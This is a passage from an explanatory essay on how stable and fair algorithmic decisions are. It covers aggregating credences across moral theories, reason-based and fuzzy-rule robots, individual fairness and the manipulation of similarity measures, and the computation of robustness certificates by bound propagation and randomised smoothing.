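Suppose giving the bed to A is 5 points better under the first theory, and giving it to B is 1,000 points better under a second theory, held with credence c. Weighted by credence, A's lead is 5 × (1 − c) − 1,000 × c, which reaches zero at c = 5/1,005, or about 0.5 per cent. A gets the bed at a credence of 0.4 per cent and B gets it at 0.6 per cent, but nobody can state a degree of belief in a moral theory that precisely.

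Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, call it a "fanatical outcome" when a theory with low credence has an outsized effect. The numbers 5 and 1,000 come from different theories, so they may not be comparable in the way that the price of insurance and the value of a house are, since those are both in money. This weakens a possible defence, that people reasonably insure their houses against a 0.5 per cent risk of fire. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale. Multiplying the second theory's numbers by ten changes no fact about morality or medicine, but it lowers the credence at which the decision switches to about 0.05 per cent.

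Ecoffet and Lehman therefore try voting systems, which don't need a common scale. In "Nash voting", each theory gets the same budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the program weights the votes by credence. They tested it on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each theory's whole budget went to the action it ranked highest. The agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes only when the budget had to last for two such decisions.

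"Variance voting" instead divides each theory's preferences by their typical spread, so that no theory gains influence just because its numbers are bigger. It responds to the stakes and can choose compromises, but it is unstable in a different way. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people, many decisions changed from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though neither utilitarianism nor deontology would ever choose the added action.

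In their example, utilitarianism gives −1 for diverting the trolley and −5 for letting it hit five people. Deontology gives −1 for diverting it and 0 for doing nothing. If the formula measures the spread from this decision alone, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. Adding the doomsday action, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, widens the utilitarian spread so much that the difference between one victim and five becomes tiny by comparison. The agent now needs a credence of about 89 per cent to divert the trolley. An agent with 70 per cent credence would therefore let five people be hit because the list included an option that neither theory favours.

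Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any deterministic voting system without a dictator must either let irrelevant options affect the result or sometimes choose an option even though every voter prefers the same alternative.

Szabo and Modgil show that the second failure can also arise when credences depend on context. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many others may need. They argue that because the robot has little time to predict what will happen to the insulin supply, it should give less weight to the utilitarian judgment of saving the insulin, so credences can differ from one action to another.

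A small change of context can flip a verdict even when every moral theory's ranking stays the same. In an invented example, one theory rates action X at 10 and action Y at 9, and another rates X at 2 and Y at 1, so both rank X higher. With equal credences, X scores 6 and Y scores 5. If the context makes the first theory less reliable about X only, and its credence for X falls to 0.38, X scores 5.04 and still wins. At 0.37, X scores 4.96 and Y wins, although both theories still rank X higher. Szabo and Modgil think such a reversal isn't necessarily undesirable, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds in every group reverses in the combined data.

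### Moral robustness and acting on reasons

Dargasz's moral robustness can be used to judge all these switches. It requires morally significant changes in behaviour to be proportional to morally significant changes in circumstances, so a morally insignificant change in circumstances must not produce a morally significant difference in behaviour.

The agent that Dargasz proposes acts on reasons instead of weighing quantities. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out the framework, which borrows its logic from the philosopher John Horty. In their example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge where people wander about and sometimes fall into the water. It has two rules:

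- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is in the water, rescue them.

When the robot can't do both, the rescue takes priority. If the priorities don't settle a conflict, the robot picks one of the consistent sets of duties at random. A "moral judge" teaches the robot its rules and priorities case by case, by telling it what it should have done and why. A filter then blocks movements that would violate the resulting duties.

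Dargasz built and tested a version of this agent, with a program as the judge. In 1,000 test runs, at least one person fell into the water in 631, and the agent carried out the rescue in all of them. It pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, always when its two duties conflicted. A rival agent, which learned from numerical rewards for rescues and penalties for pushing, rescued people in all 874 runs that required it and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. Dargasz considers this overfitting, because the rival had learned the fixed drowning time of one simulated world.

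Dargasz then made drowning random and started every run in the conflict. A collision now had a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person off the bridge. The reason-based agent went straight to the rescue each time. With a 0.1 chance of drowning at each step, it arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone off the bridge in 456 runs. With a chance of 0.11, it arrived in time in 719 runs (the thesis prints 0.1 for this run, but the surrounding text describes a change to 0.11). With a chance of 0.3, it arrived in time in 413 runs and still pushed someone off the bridge in 450.

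According to Dargasz, an agent that maximises rewards could unexpectedly switch between waiting and rushing when the chance of drowning moves from 0.10 to 0.11, a change that probably has no moral significance. Dargasz did not observe such a switch in the thesis, because the method used to build the rival agent doesn't work in random environments, but it is easy to construct an example. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 1 for pushing someone and 4.8 for a drowning, and that waiting one step adds exactly that step's risk of drowning. Rushing has an expected penalty of 0.5. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.48 when the risk is 0.10 and 0.528 when it is 0.11, so the agent waits in the first case and rushes in the second, although the designers may never have intended it to switch there.

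This switch is mild, though, because both actions have nearly the same expected penalty at that point. The reason-based agent avoids the switch, but it would still rush at a drowning risk of 0.001, where the expected penalty would be 0.5 for rushing and only 0.0048 for waiting.

Dargasz admits that ignoring estimated consequences is a significant limitation, and that there could be a level of risk at which the priority should change. The agent never overreacts to a slightly higher risk of drowning, but it also fails to react when the risk triples. This meets only half of the definition of proportionality, which also requires that a significant change in circumstances affect the decision.

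The thesis suggests making the order of priorities depend on the case. An extra rule would give priority to the duty not to push whenever a safe move still leaves the rescue with good enough prospects. This rule brings back a switch at whatever level counts as "good enough", but the level now appears openly in the agent's reasons, where people can inspect and debate it. Dargasz calls such levels "ethical hyper-parameters" and argues that programmers shouldn't choose them arbitrarily. The existing agent already has one, because its filter blocks moves when the estimated risk of pushing someone exceeds 0.8.

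### Fuzzy rules and what their verification covers

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, which seems to allow more gradual decisions. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, apply it to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and converts the ratings into degrees of membership in sets such as "medium" and "high". Rules then use these degrees to determine a level of risk, and use the risk to choose an action. Each rule has a certainty factor, a number for how much confidence the rule deserves.

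Even when the premises change gradually, the action still changes abruptly. For example, a patient in average mental condition may have an illness whose severity is "high" to degree h and "medium" to degree 1 − h. In Dyoub and Lisi's scheme, the strength of a conclusion is the strength of its weakest premise times the rule's certainty factor. A chain of two rules, each with a factor of 0.9, leads from high severity to "try again now", which gives that conclusion a strength of 0.81 × h. Another chain of two rules, each with a factor of 0.7, leads from medium severity to "try again later", with a strength of 0.49 × (1 − h). If the robot picks the stronger conclusion, it tries again later at h = 0.37 and immediately at h = 0.38. The certainty factors have moved the switch well below h = 0.5, perhaps unintentionally.

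Dyoub and Lisi offer formal verification of such models, but it covers only the structure of the rules. They translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions, and trace every state the tokens can reach. This lets them look for four kinds of error:

- missing rules, which leave a condition that nothing can establish or a conclusion that leads nowhere
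- rules that contradict each other
- rules that go round in a loop
- redundant rules

None of these checks compares the robot's decision for one patient with its decision for a slightly different patient. For example, the rules for a patient in bad mental condition assign low risk when her illness is mild and high risk when it is moderate, with no rule for medium risk. If the robot follows the strongest rule, it goes straight from accepting her refusal to immediately pressing her again. Averaging the conclusions into a single risk figure, as Dyoub and Lisi's risk module does, could make this change more gradual, but the rules would pass the structural checks either way.

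*fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) describes a later version of the model that labels each rule with ethical principles. It also checks that every principle has at least one rule, that no two rules are duplicates, and that rules serving incompatible principles are never active together. Dyoub and Lisi report no such conflict in the care-robot example, but their diagram gives each patient exactly one level of severity. If "low" and "medium" overlap, as fuzzy sets usually do, a patient in bad mental condition can activate a rule for autonomy and a rule for preventing harm at the same time. The verdict switches in these overlaps, so the check misses the cases that matter most for stability.

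Dyoub and Lisi treat whether the decisions are good as a separate question, which they call validation. In the 2025 paper, they compared the model with two reference cases from an expert, each of which required a strength above 0.7. The model passed one with 0.72 and failed the other with 0.64. The 2026 version compares the model with several stakeholders, such as a patient advocate, a doctor and a hospital ethics board, and counts it as valid if, for every input, at least one of them would accept its decision. The robot could therefore pass even if it accepted one patient's refusal and immediately pressed an almost identical patient to change her mind, as long as the advocate approved of the first decision and the doctor approved of the second.

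## Deciding which changes count as small

To call two patients almost identical, we need a way to measure how much they differ. Upreti and colleagues leave this similarity measure, d, to the designers, and the choice matters at least as much as the size of the constant L. A larger L loosens the stability guarantee by the same factor for every pair of cases, but a different d changes which pairs count as close.

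### Close in numbers, in wording or in morality

The hospital could compare files by adding up the raw differences between their numbers. If one patient's heart rate rises from 80 to 83 beats per minute and another's blood potassium rises from 4.0 to 7.0 millimoles per litre, this method counts the changes as equal because both are 3. Yet the change in heart rate is trivial, while the change in potassium can stop the heart. If the file records consent as 1 and refusal as 0, a patient's withdrawal of consent counts as a change of only 1.

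Doctors can partly solve the problem of comparing changes in different measurements by rescaling each measurement according to how dangerous a change in it is. But no medical fact determines how far a patient's potassium would have to rise to count as a change as large as withdrawing consent.

Comparing the wording works no better. Dropping one word, "not", from "The patient does not consent to surgery" reverses its meaning. "She has refused the operation" means the same as the original but shares only the word "the" with it. A measure that counts inserted, deleted and replaced words therefore rates the first sentence as closer to a consent than to another refusal. Changing "with" to "without" in "operated with her consent" also replaces only one word, but it turns an ordinary operation into an assault.

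If the hospital proved that no change of a single word in this file could alter the program's recommendation, it would also have proved that the program recommends the same thing whether or not the patient consents. Some language models overlook a "not", but even a program that understood every word could meet this specification only by ignoring the patient's refusal.

A measure of similarity in meaning would correctly count the paraphrase as a small change, but it wouldn't always match moral similarity either. "Mr Khan, a bus driver" and "Ms Taylor, a judge" describe very different people, and the difference shouldn't affect who gets the bed.

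A poor measure can therefore make the Lipschitz condition too strict or too loose. The condition requires similar treatment even where the facts call for different treatment if the measure puts two cases too close together, and it allows almost any difference in treatment if the measure puts them too far apart.

### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) bases a theory of fair decisions, now called individual fairness, on a measure of how similar people are. Its main example is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by income, browsing history and similar data. A bank used these groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers.

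In the theory, a classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. It has to satisfy a Lipschitz condition:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y

Here d is the distance between two people, and D is the distance between their distributions. The constant is 1 because the designers build the scale into d. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes.

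Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants from the same school have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The measure ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. A program trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 probability of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The statistical distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows. The college could satisfy the condition equally well by raising the poorer applicant to 0.89 or lowering the richer one to 0.71.

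Dwork and colleagues pick the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. The loss measures how bad each outcome is for the organisation making the decision. Since both the expected loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds this classifier efficiently.

In an invented example, a college wants to admit Pat and reject Quinn, but the measure puts them 0.1 apart. The college assigns a loss of 2 to rejecting Pat and a loss of 1 to admitting Quinn. If p and q are their chances of admission, the linear program minimises 2(1 − p) + q, subject to |p − q| ≤ 0.1. The best solution admits Pat for certain and gives Quinn a chance of 0.9. If the two losses are swapped, the best solution rejects Quinn for certain and gives Pat a chance of 0.1. So the same measure allows the college to make it very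 likely that both are admitted or very likely that both are rejected, depending on its own interests. Dwork and colleagues remark that a classifier which gives everyone the same distribution over outcomes always satisfies the condition.

The choice of D matters too. If two patients have chances of 0.02 and 0.01 of getting a scarce drug, the statistical distance is only 0.01, although one patient's chance is twice the other's. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative that takes the logarithm of the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller for each outcome, and uses the highest result. Here that is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the measure puts the patients 0.01 apart, this difference is allowed under the statistical distance but not under the alternative.

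The condition allows very different treatment of people whom the measure puts far apart. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10 per cent of the population and mostly has low credit scores. In a population of 100, the low-credit group contains 9 of the 10 minority members and 9 of the 90 other people. The measure puts this group far from everyone else, so a hostile company could show all 18 an offensive advertisement without violating the condition. That would drive away 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of the majority.

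### Drawing an outcome or picking the likeliest

The condition limits how much people's chances can differ, so it protects people only if the organisation draws the outcome at random. Dwork and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds whatever is done to the outcome after the draw. For example, the advertising network can draw a group for each visitor, and the bank can then assign a card to each group.

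Picking the most probable outcome instead of drawing one at random can violate the condition. Suppose two applicants are 0.01 apart and have admission probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, which satisfies the condition. If the college admits everyone whose probability is above one half, one applicant's chance becomes 1 and the other's becomes 0, a difference a hundred times larger than the condition allows.

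Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that applying a threshold to a fair score can produce an unfair decision rule. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) add that, on a connected range of inputs, a rule without randomness can satisfy the condition only if it gives every input the same decision, as the halving argument implies. A hospital or college that wants one definite answer per file will be tempted to skip the random draw, but if it does, the guarantee no longer applies to its decisions.

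### Similar treatment that is still wrong

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness. A program that rejects every college applicant satisfies the condition, yet applicants who would have done well could rightly complain. A program that scores people's risk of reoffending also satisfies it if its makers take scores that already do and raise them all by the same large amount. The differences between people's scores stay the same, but everyone is now rated more dangerous for no reason.

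One could reply that these programs are unjust or harmful without being unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair would be using the word correctly, and that even if the reply were right, it would make the condition less useful, because the condition would then permit plainly wrong decisions. The choice of word hardly matters for the argument from stability to trust, since both programs are fully stable and neither is trustworthy.

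Fleisher also worries about where the measure comes from. Some researchers ask people to judge how similar various pairs are and fit a measure to the answers. Averaging over many judges removes random errors but not shared ones. If every judge places poor applicants 0.2 too far from rich ones, the average of a thousand judges is still 0.2 too far. Fleisher therefore recommends also comparing outcomes between social groups, which can reveal a bias that nobody notices in single pairs.

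Even unbiased judges would need to know which features are fair to consider. Fleisher compares two universities whose programs both consider race. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The other adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to preparation for it. Under the second university's measure of similarity, a white applicant with 1400 points is close to a Black applicant with 1250. Each university can construct a measure under which its own program satisfies the condition, so telling the two programs apart takes a judgment about fairness that the condition can't supply.

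Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have equal grades and SAT scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and an admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and gets 1320 instead of 1300, and the committee reasonably remains undecided. Suppose the quality of an application is measured by its distance from that of Alice, an ideal applicant. Since the committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, both must be equally far from Alice. After the retake, Claire must be closer to Alice than before but still as far from her as Bridget is, and no set of numbers meets all these requirements.

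This argument is weaker than it looks, because it treats the measure as a ranking. The Lipschitz condition only limits how differently the college may treat each pair. A measure could put Bridget 0.1 from Claire, both before and after the second test, and put the two versions of Claire 0.01 apart. Those distances are consistent, and the committee can accept them without preferring anyone. The objection still holds in one respect, because nobody can say why charity work and science prizes should be 0.1 apart instead of 0.3, and the guarantee depends on that number.

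### Scores that satisfy the condition and harm a group

Fleisher's two programs treat everyone equally badly. Räz proves that a program can also satisfy the condition while targeting a group, and calls this gerrymandering. The method is to start with scores that satisfy the condition and change them without moving any two further apart, so the new scores also satisfy it.

One such change flattens part of the scale. An employer gives every applicant between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.4, and lowers all higher scores by 0.1. Suppose eight of ten women but only one of ten men score 0.5, everyone else scores 0.3 or 0.7, and the employer interviews people who score at least 0.5. The change costs eight women and one man their interviews. (The figures are an illustration.)

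Räz's "folding map" can even reverse the order of applicants. For an interval from a to b, it changes a score x as follows:

- x stays the same if it is below a
- x becomes 2a − x if it lies between a and b
- x becomes x − 2(b − a) if it is above b

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, an applicant at 0.6 drops to 0.4 while one at 0.5 stays there, so the weaker applicant now ranks higher.

To prove that no two scores move apart, Räz considers each case of where they can lie. If both lie in the same part of the scale, their distance doesn't change, because the map only shifts or mirrors that part. If one lies e above b and the other lies f below b, inside the interval, they start e + f apart and end |e − f| apart, which is no farther. The same holds for scores on either side of a. If one lies e above b and the other f below a, they start e + f + (b − a) apart and end |e + f − (b − a)| apart, again no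 farther. The map is like folding a strip of paper, which can bring two marks closer together but can't move them apart.

Räz acknowledges that the manipulation singles out a group only if the group's scores are distributed differently from other people's, and that comparing average scores between groups would expose some of the manipulation.

Whoever chooses the measure of distance between files can keep the stability requirement from restricting decisions at all. If the files contain fingerprints or DNA sequences, no two people have the same file. A measure that puts all different files at distance 1 then permits any decisions, because two distributions can't be more than 1 apart in statistical distance. At the other extreme, a measure that puts everyone at distance 0 permits only a rule that gives everyone the same distribution of decisions.

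Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that individual fairness also fails to treat people truly as individuals. Räz replies that it can treat them as individuals if the data about each person are detailed enough. But if every difference counts fully, the requirement to treat similar people similarly no longer rules anything out.

### Who sets the measure

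Dwork and colleagues say the measure has to come from outside the formula. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Lenders, colleges and advertisers already use such measures, often without stating them, and publishing a measure lets people dispute it. If an outside body sets the measure, the company can't choose an empty one, which is a good answer to part of Räz's argument, but the company can still fold the scores.

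They also admit that one of the hardest parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that a suitable measure is available. They mention AALIM as a possible starting point. This project helps cardiologists by finding patients with similar heart sounds, scans and reports. Fleisher doubts that AALIM would include the necessary moral judgments. Two patients can have very similar hearts even when only one has agreed to surgery.

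Specifying a distance for every pair is also a lot of work, since a thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, suggest asking a panel of experts to score only a small sample of pairs. This gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the average difference in treatment over large sets of pairs. Suppose the pairs in one such set are 0.01 apart on average, and the guarantee has a tolerance of 0.01. If scores range from −1 to 1, then in at least nine pairs out of ten, the two scores differ by no more than the pair's own distance plus 0.2. That is a loose limit for people who are almost alike, and scores in the remaining pairs may differ by more.

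Other researchers do without a written measure. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) builds on earlier work in which an auditor only has to report one violation when any exist, and on a later version that combines auditors with conflicting opinions. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) still calls the difficulty of learning the measure a barrier to using individual fairness in practice. It proposes learning the measure from answers to questions of the form "is this person more similar to that one or to a third?"

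Ben-David and colleagues say that the similarity condition "outsources" defining fair decisions to the search for a measure of similarity. They add that researchers often take this measure from the output layer of the model they are testing. Such a test tends to justify whatever the model has learned. A hospital would have the same problem if it used its own program's scores to decide which patients are similar.

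The main contribution of Ben-David and colleagues is to require that every violation of individual fairness be provable from a small set of people, and that the proof still hold when more people enter the data. For the similarity condition, two people are enough. To show unfairness, a rejected applicant needs a comparison, such as a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Graduating with distinction elsewhere would show that the university made a mistake, but not that it was unfair. Equal admission rates between groups don't meet the requirement, because one more applicant can turn an unequal result into an equal one.

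They also require the evidence to identify who is worse off, which Dwork and colleagues' condition doesn't do. Suppose a college admits one of a hundred very similar applicants and rejects the rest. Ninety-nine people have a complaint, but the easiest way to satisfy the condition is to reject the hundredth as well, which harms that person and helps nobody. A hospital that looked only at its program's stability could improve its record in the same way, by withdrawing a treatment from the few patients who get it.

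### Whether the relevant features can be listed in advance

Fleisher's point about prior judgments belongs to an old dispute about treating like cases alike. Schauer complained that the maxim is empty without a criterion of likeness. The law professor Peter Westen had gone further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that the criterion has to come from a rule about who should get the treatment in question. He concluded that comparing people adds nothing, because anyone who has the rule can apply it to each person separately.

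Johnson and Jordan reject this charge, and the framework of Dwork and colleagues partly avoids it. The framework's similarity measure doesn't determine how to treat anyone, since the college could admit both Pat and Quinn or reject both, so comparing them does add a constraint. Westen could reply that the moral judgment still comes from a rule. The measure in Fleisher's example ignores family wealth only because someone has already decided that wealth is no ground for admission.

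The philosopher R. M. Hare thought a requirement of this kind is part of the meaning of moral words. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argues that anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must judge the same about every relevantly similar case, including cases where the roles are reversed. He calls this universalisability. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says he ought to have A imprisoned, he must accept that C ought to have B imprisoned. If he can't accept that, he has to give up his judgment about A.

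Universalisability is a much weaker requirement than stability. It requires the same judgement only in cases that share all their relevant features, which a similarity measure would put at distance 0, and not in cases a small distance apart. Hare also stresses that a universal principle can be very specific. "Never lie" is more general than "never lie except to save a life", but both are universal. A minimum driving age of 16 is also universal, despite its sharp cut-off.

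Hare doesn't list the relevant features either. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he holds that treating a feature as morally relevant already means applying a moral principle to it. On this view, designers can't agree on a neutral measure of similarity before they address the ethics.

Jonathan Dancy doubts that there is a complete set of principles from which to draw such a list. He defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on a supply of principles. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he notes that having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but not if the friend stole it from a library. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he points out that a promise made under duress may give no reason to do what was promised. Whether a feature counts for an action, against it, or not at all can depend on the rest of the case.

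If Dancy is right, fixed weights can't capture moral similarity. The 2026 proposal to learn a measure from comparisons uses a Mahalanobis distance, a weighted distance that depends only on how two files differ. Suppose two files are identical except that one records consent and the other a refusal. The distance between them is the same whether both patients are alert or both are too sedated for either answer to mean anything.

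Designers can fix this by adding a combined feature, "consented while alert". Defenders of moral principles answer Dancy similarly, saying that the reason to return the book was always that one had borrowed it from its rightful owner. Dancy doubts that such additions ever end, because some further fact could cancel the expanded reason too. Neither side seems able to prove its case for all of ethics. But if the hospital's designers overlook even one such fact, their measure will misjudge how similar two patients are.

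In an earlier version of the paper on gerrymandering, Räz (2022) proposed an ideal called "Leibniz fairness", which avoids listing features by specifying the right chances for each person in a group individually, after considering everything about them. That leaves nothing to manipulate, but it doesn't cover newcomers, and adding one may change how the others should be treated. A proof of stability has to cover inputs that nobody has examined yet, so it needs a general description of which changes are small.

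Dancy does allow that some features count by default unless something in the case cancels them, and designers could treat small changes the same way. The hospital could count rounding a temperature from 37.96 °C to 38.0 °C as small by default and keep a list of known exceptions. Patients who have just had chemotherapy would be one exception, because many hospitals treat a fever of 38 °C in these patients as an emergency, and the rounding could determine whether they get antibiotics within the hour.

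## How a proof of stability is computed

Once the hospital has decided which changes count as small, it still has to show that none of them changes who gets the bed. Researchers call a proof of this for one decision a certificate. When only a few changes are possible, a computer can run the program on every altered file and check that the decision stays the same. But if heart rate, temperature and potassium level can each take 1,000 slightly different values, there are a billion combinations, and real files contain many more measurements. Engineers therefore look for proofs that cover all the changes at once.

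### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

The simplest certificate needs only two numbers: the margin, and the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the input. Let g(x) be A's score minus B's score on file x, so that A gets the bed whenever g(x) is positive. If g satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L, then for any altered file x′:

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L · d(x, x′)

The right side stays positive as long as the distance d(x, x′) is less than g(x)/L. The certified radius is therefore

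R = g(x) / L

In the hospital example, A leads B by 0.04. If the lead changes by at most 1 per unit of input, the radius is 0.04, and A gets the bed for every file less than 0.04 away from the original. At a distance of exactly 0.04, the patients could tie. If the lead could change by up to 10 per unit, the radius would be 0.004.

An engineer can easily get L wrong by a factor of two. If the engineer shows that each patient's score changes by at most 1 per unit of input, the lead can change by up to 2, because A's score might fall while B's rises. L is then 2, and the radius is 0.02.

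When the lead is a straight-line function of the input, the certificate is exact. If p is the probability that A's infection responds to drugs, A's lead is 0.60p − 0.38, so L is 0.60. At p = 0.70 the lead is 0.04 and the radius is 0.04 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.0667. The lower edge of that radius is p = 0.6333, which is where the decision switches. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the corresponding formula for a linear rule with many inputs. The rule picks an option by the sign of w·x + b, where x lists the inputs and w lists their weights, and the distance to the switch is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w.

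A program that picks one patient out of thirty makes many comparisons, and a certificate has to cover every one that can affect the choice. Rozenblit, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of argument in *Graph Representation via Elements of Discrete Morse and Cobordism Theories* for a program that extracts a simplified skeleton from a graph, such as a road network. The program makes finitely many comparisons, and if each has a positive margin, small enough perturbations leave the skeleton unchanged. When all the comparisons are equally sensitive to the input, the one with the smallest margin determines the radius.

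L is hard to find for a neural network. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple function. An engineer can bound the sensitivity of each layer and multiply the results to get an upper bound on L. If each of ten layers can double a change, the bound is 1,024, and A's certified radius falls to about 0.00004. The true sensitivity may be far lower, because the second layer may shrink the changes that the first one doubles. Cohen and colleagues note that bounds on a constant for the whole network tend to be very loose for networks that can represent complicated functions, and that computing a bound for the neighbourhood of a single input is intractable in general. A certificate based on a loose bound is still valid, but its radius can be too small to be useful.

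### Pushing intervals through the program

Bound propagation, which doesn't need a single constant, starts with a range for each input, computes a range for each intermediate result, and ends with a range for A's lead. If that whole range is positive, A gets the bed for every combination of inputs within the starting ranges.

Suppose a program computes A's lead from a severity reading x between 0 and 1 (the function is an illustration):

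u = max(0, x − 0.3)

v = max(0, x − 0.5)

lead = u − v − 0.16

A's lead grows with severity between 0.3 and 0.5 and stays constant above 0.5. At x = 0.5, u is 0.2 and v is 0, so the lead is 0.04. The function max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is a standard component of neural networks.

If the reading could be wrong by up to 0.01, x lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Then u lies between 0.19 and 0.21, and v between 0 and 0.01. The lowest lead these ranges allow is 0.19 − 0.01 − 0.16 = 0.02, and the highest is 0.21 − 0 − 0.16 = 0.05. Both are positive, so the decision is certified.

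If the reading could be wrong by 0.03, u lies between 0.17 and 0.23 and v between 0 and 0.03, which gives a lead between −0.02 and 0.07. This range includes negative numbers, so the method can't issue a certificate. Yet A would get the bed at every reading from 0.47 to 0.53. A lead of −0.02 would require x to be 0.47 in the formula for u and 0.53 in the formula for v at the same time. The lowest possible lead is 0.01, at x = 0.47.

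The computed range contains every lead that can occur, and usually some that can't. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if such an enlarged set of outputs satisfies a property, the true network must satisfy it too. The reverse doesn't hold, so a decision may be stable even if the attempt to prove it fails. Computer scientists call such methods sound but incomplete.

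Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose a and b each lie between −r and r, and a layer computes a + b and a − b, which each lie between −2r and 2r. If the next layer adds and subtracts those results, it gets 2a and 2b, which still lie between −2r and 2r. But interval arithmetic treats a + b and a − b as if they could vary independently, so it gives −4r to 4r. After ten such layers it gives ±1,024r, when the true range is ±32r. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with depth, and that they became too loose to give any result for BERT, a language model from 2018.

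One remedy is to use shapes that record which quantities vary together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes, which express every number in a layer in terms of the same basic sources of variation. A zonotope records that a + b and a − b depend on the same a and b, so b cancels when the next layer adds them. Weighted sums then lose no precision, and neither does a ReLU if its input keeps the same sign throughout the range. If the input can have either sign, the output has a kink, and the method must enclose it in a larger shape. For readings from 0.47 to 0.53, u has no kink but v has one, at 0.5.

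Exact verifiers split the problem at its kinks. For readings from 0.47 to 0.50, v is 0 and u is between 0.17 and 0.20, so the lead is between 0.01 and 0.04. For readings from 0.50 to 0.53, u is between 0.20 and 0.23 and v is between 0 and 0.03, so the lead is between 0.01 and 0.07. The lead is positive in both cases, which proves that A gets the bed at every reading from 0.47 to 0.53. If the reading could be wrong by 0.05, splitting could not give a proof, because at x = 0.45 the lead is −0.01 and B gets the bed. The verifier could find this counterexample.

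With enough time, an exact verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. But each split can double the number of cases, so fifty ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign may produce over a quadrillion combinations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time as networks grow. The paper adds that verifiers for large networks therefore usually give incomplete answers.

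The best current tools split the problem only where they have to. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, encloses each kink between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to get the tightest bound. If the bound is still inconclusive, the tool splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops a part as soon as the bounds prove it safe.

### Adding random noise

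Randomised smoothing can be applied to any program f that picks an option. It treats f as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. The method uses f to build a new procedure g, which makes many copies of the file, adds random noise to each, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the option that f picks most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose f picks the most common option with probability p₁ and the next most common with probability p₂. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same option for every file within the radius

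R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.28 for p = 0.9. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With only two options, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁)

If the hospital uses noise of 0.5 and f returns A for 90 per cent of the noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

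Altering the file shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof assumes only that f picks A for 90 per cent of the original cloud. In the worst case for A, f separates the two options by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 0.64 away from the original file. A shift of 0.3 towards this boundary reduces A's share to about 75 per cent, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to exactly half. Any other f that picks A for 90 per cent of the original cloud leaves A at least as large a share, so g can't switch to B when the shift is smaller than 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

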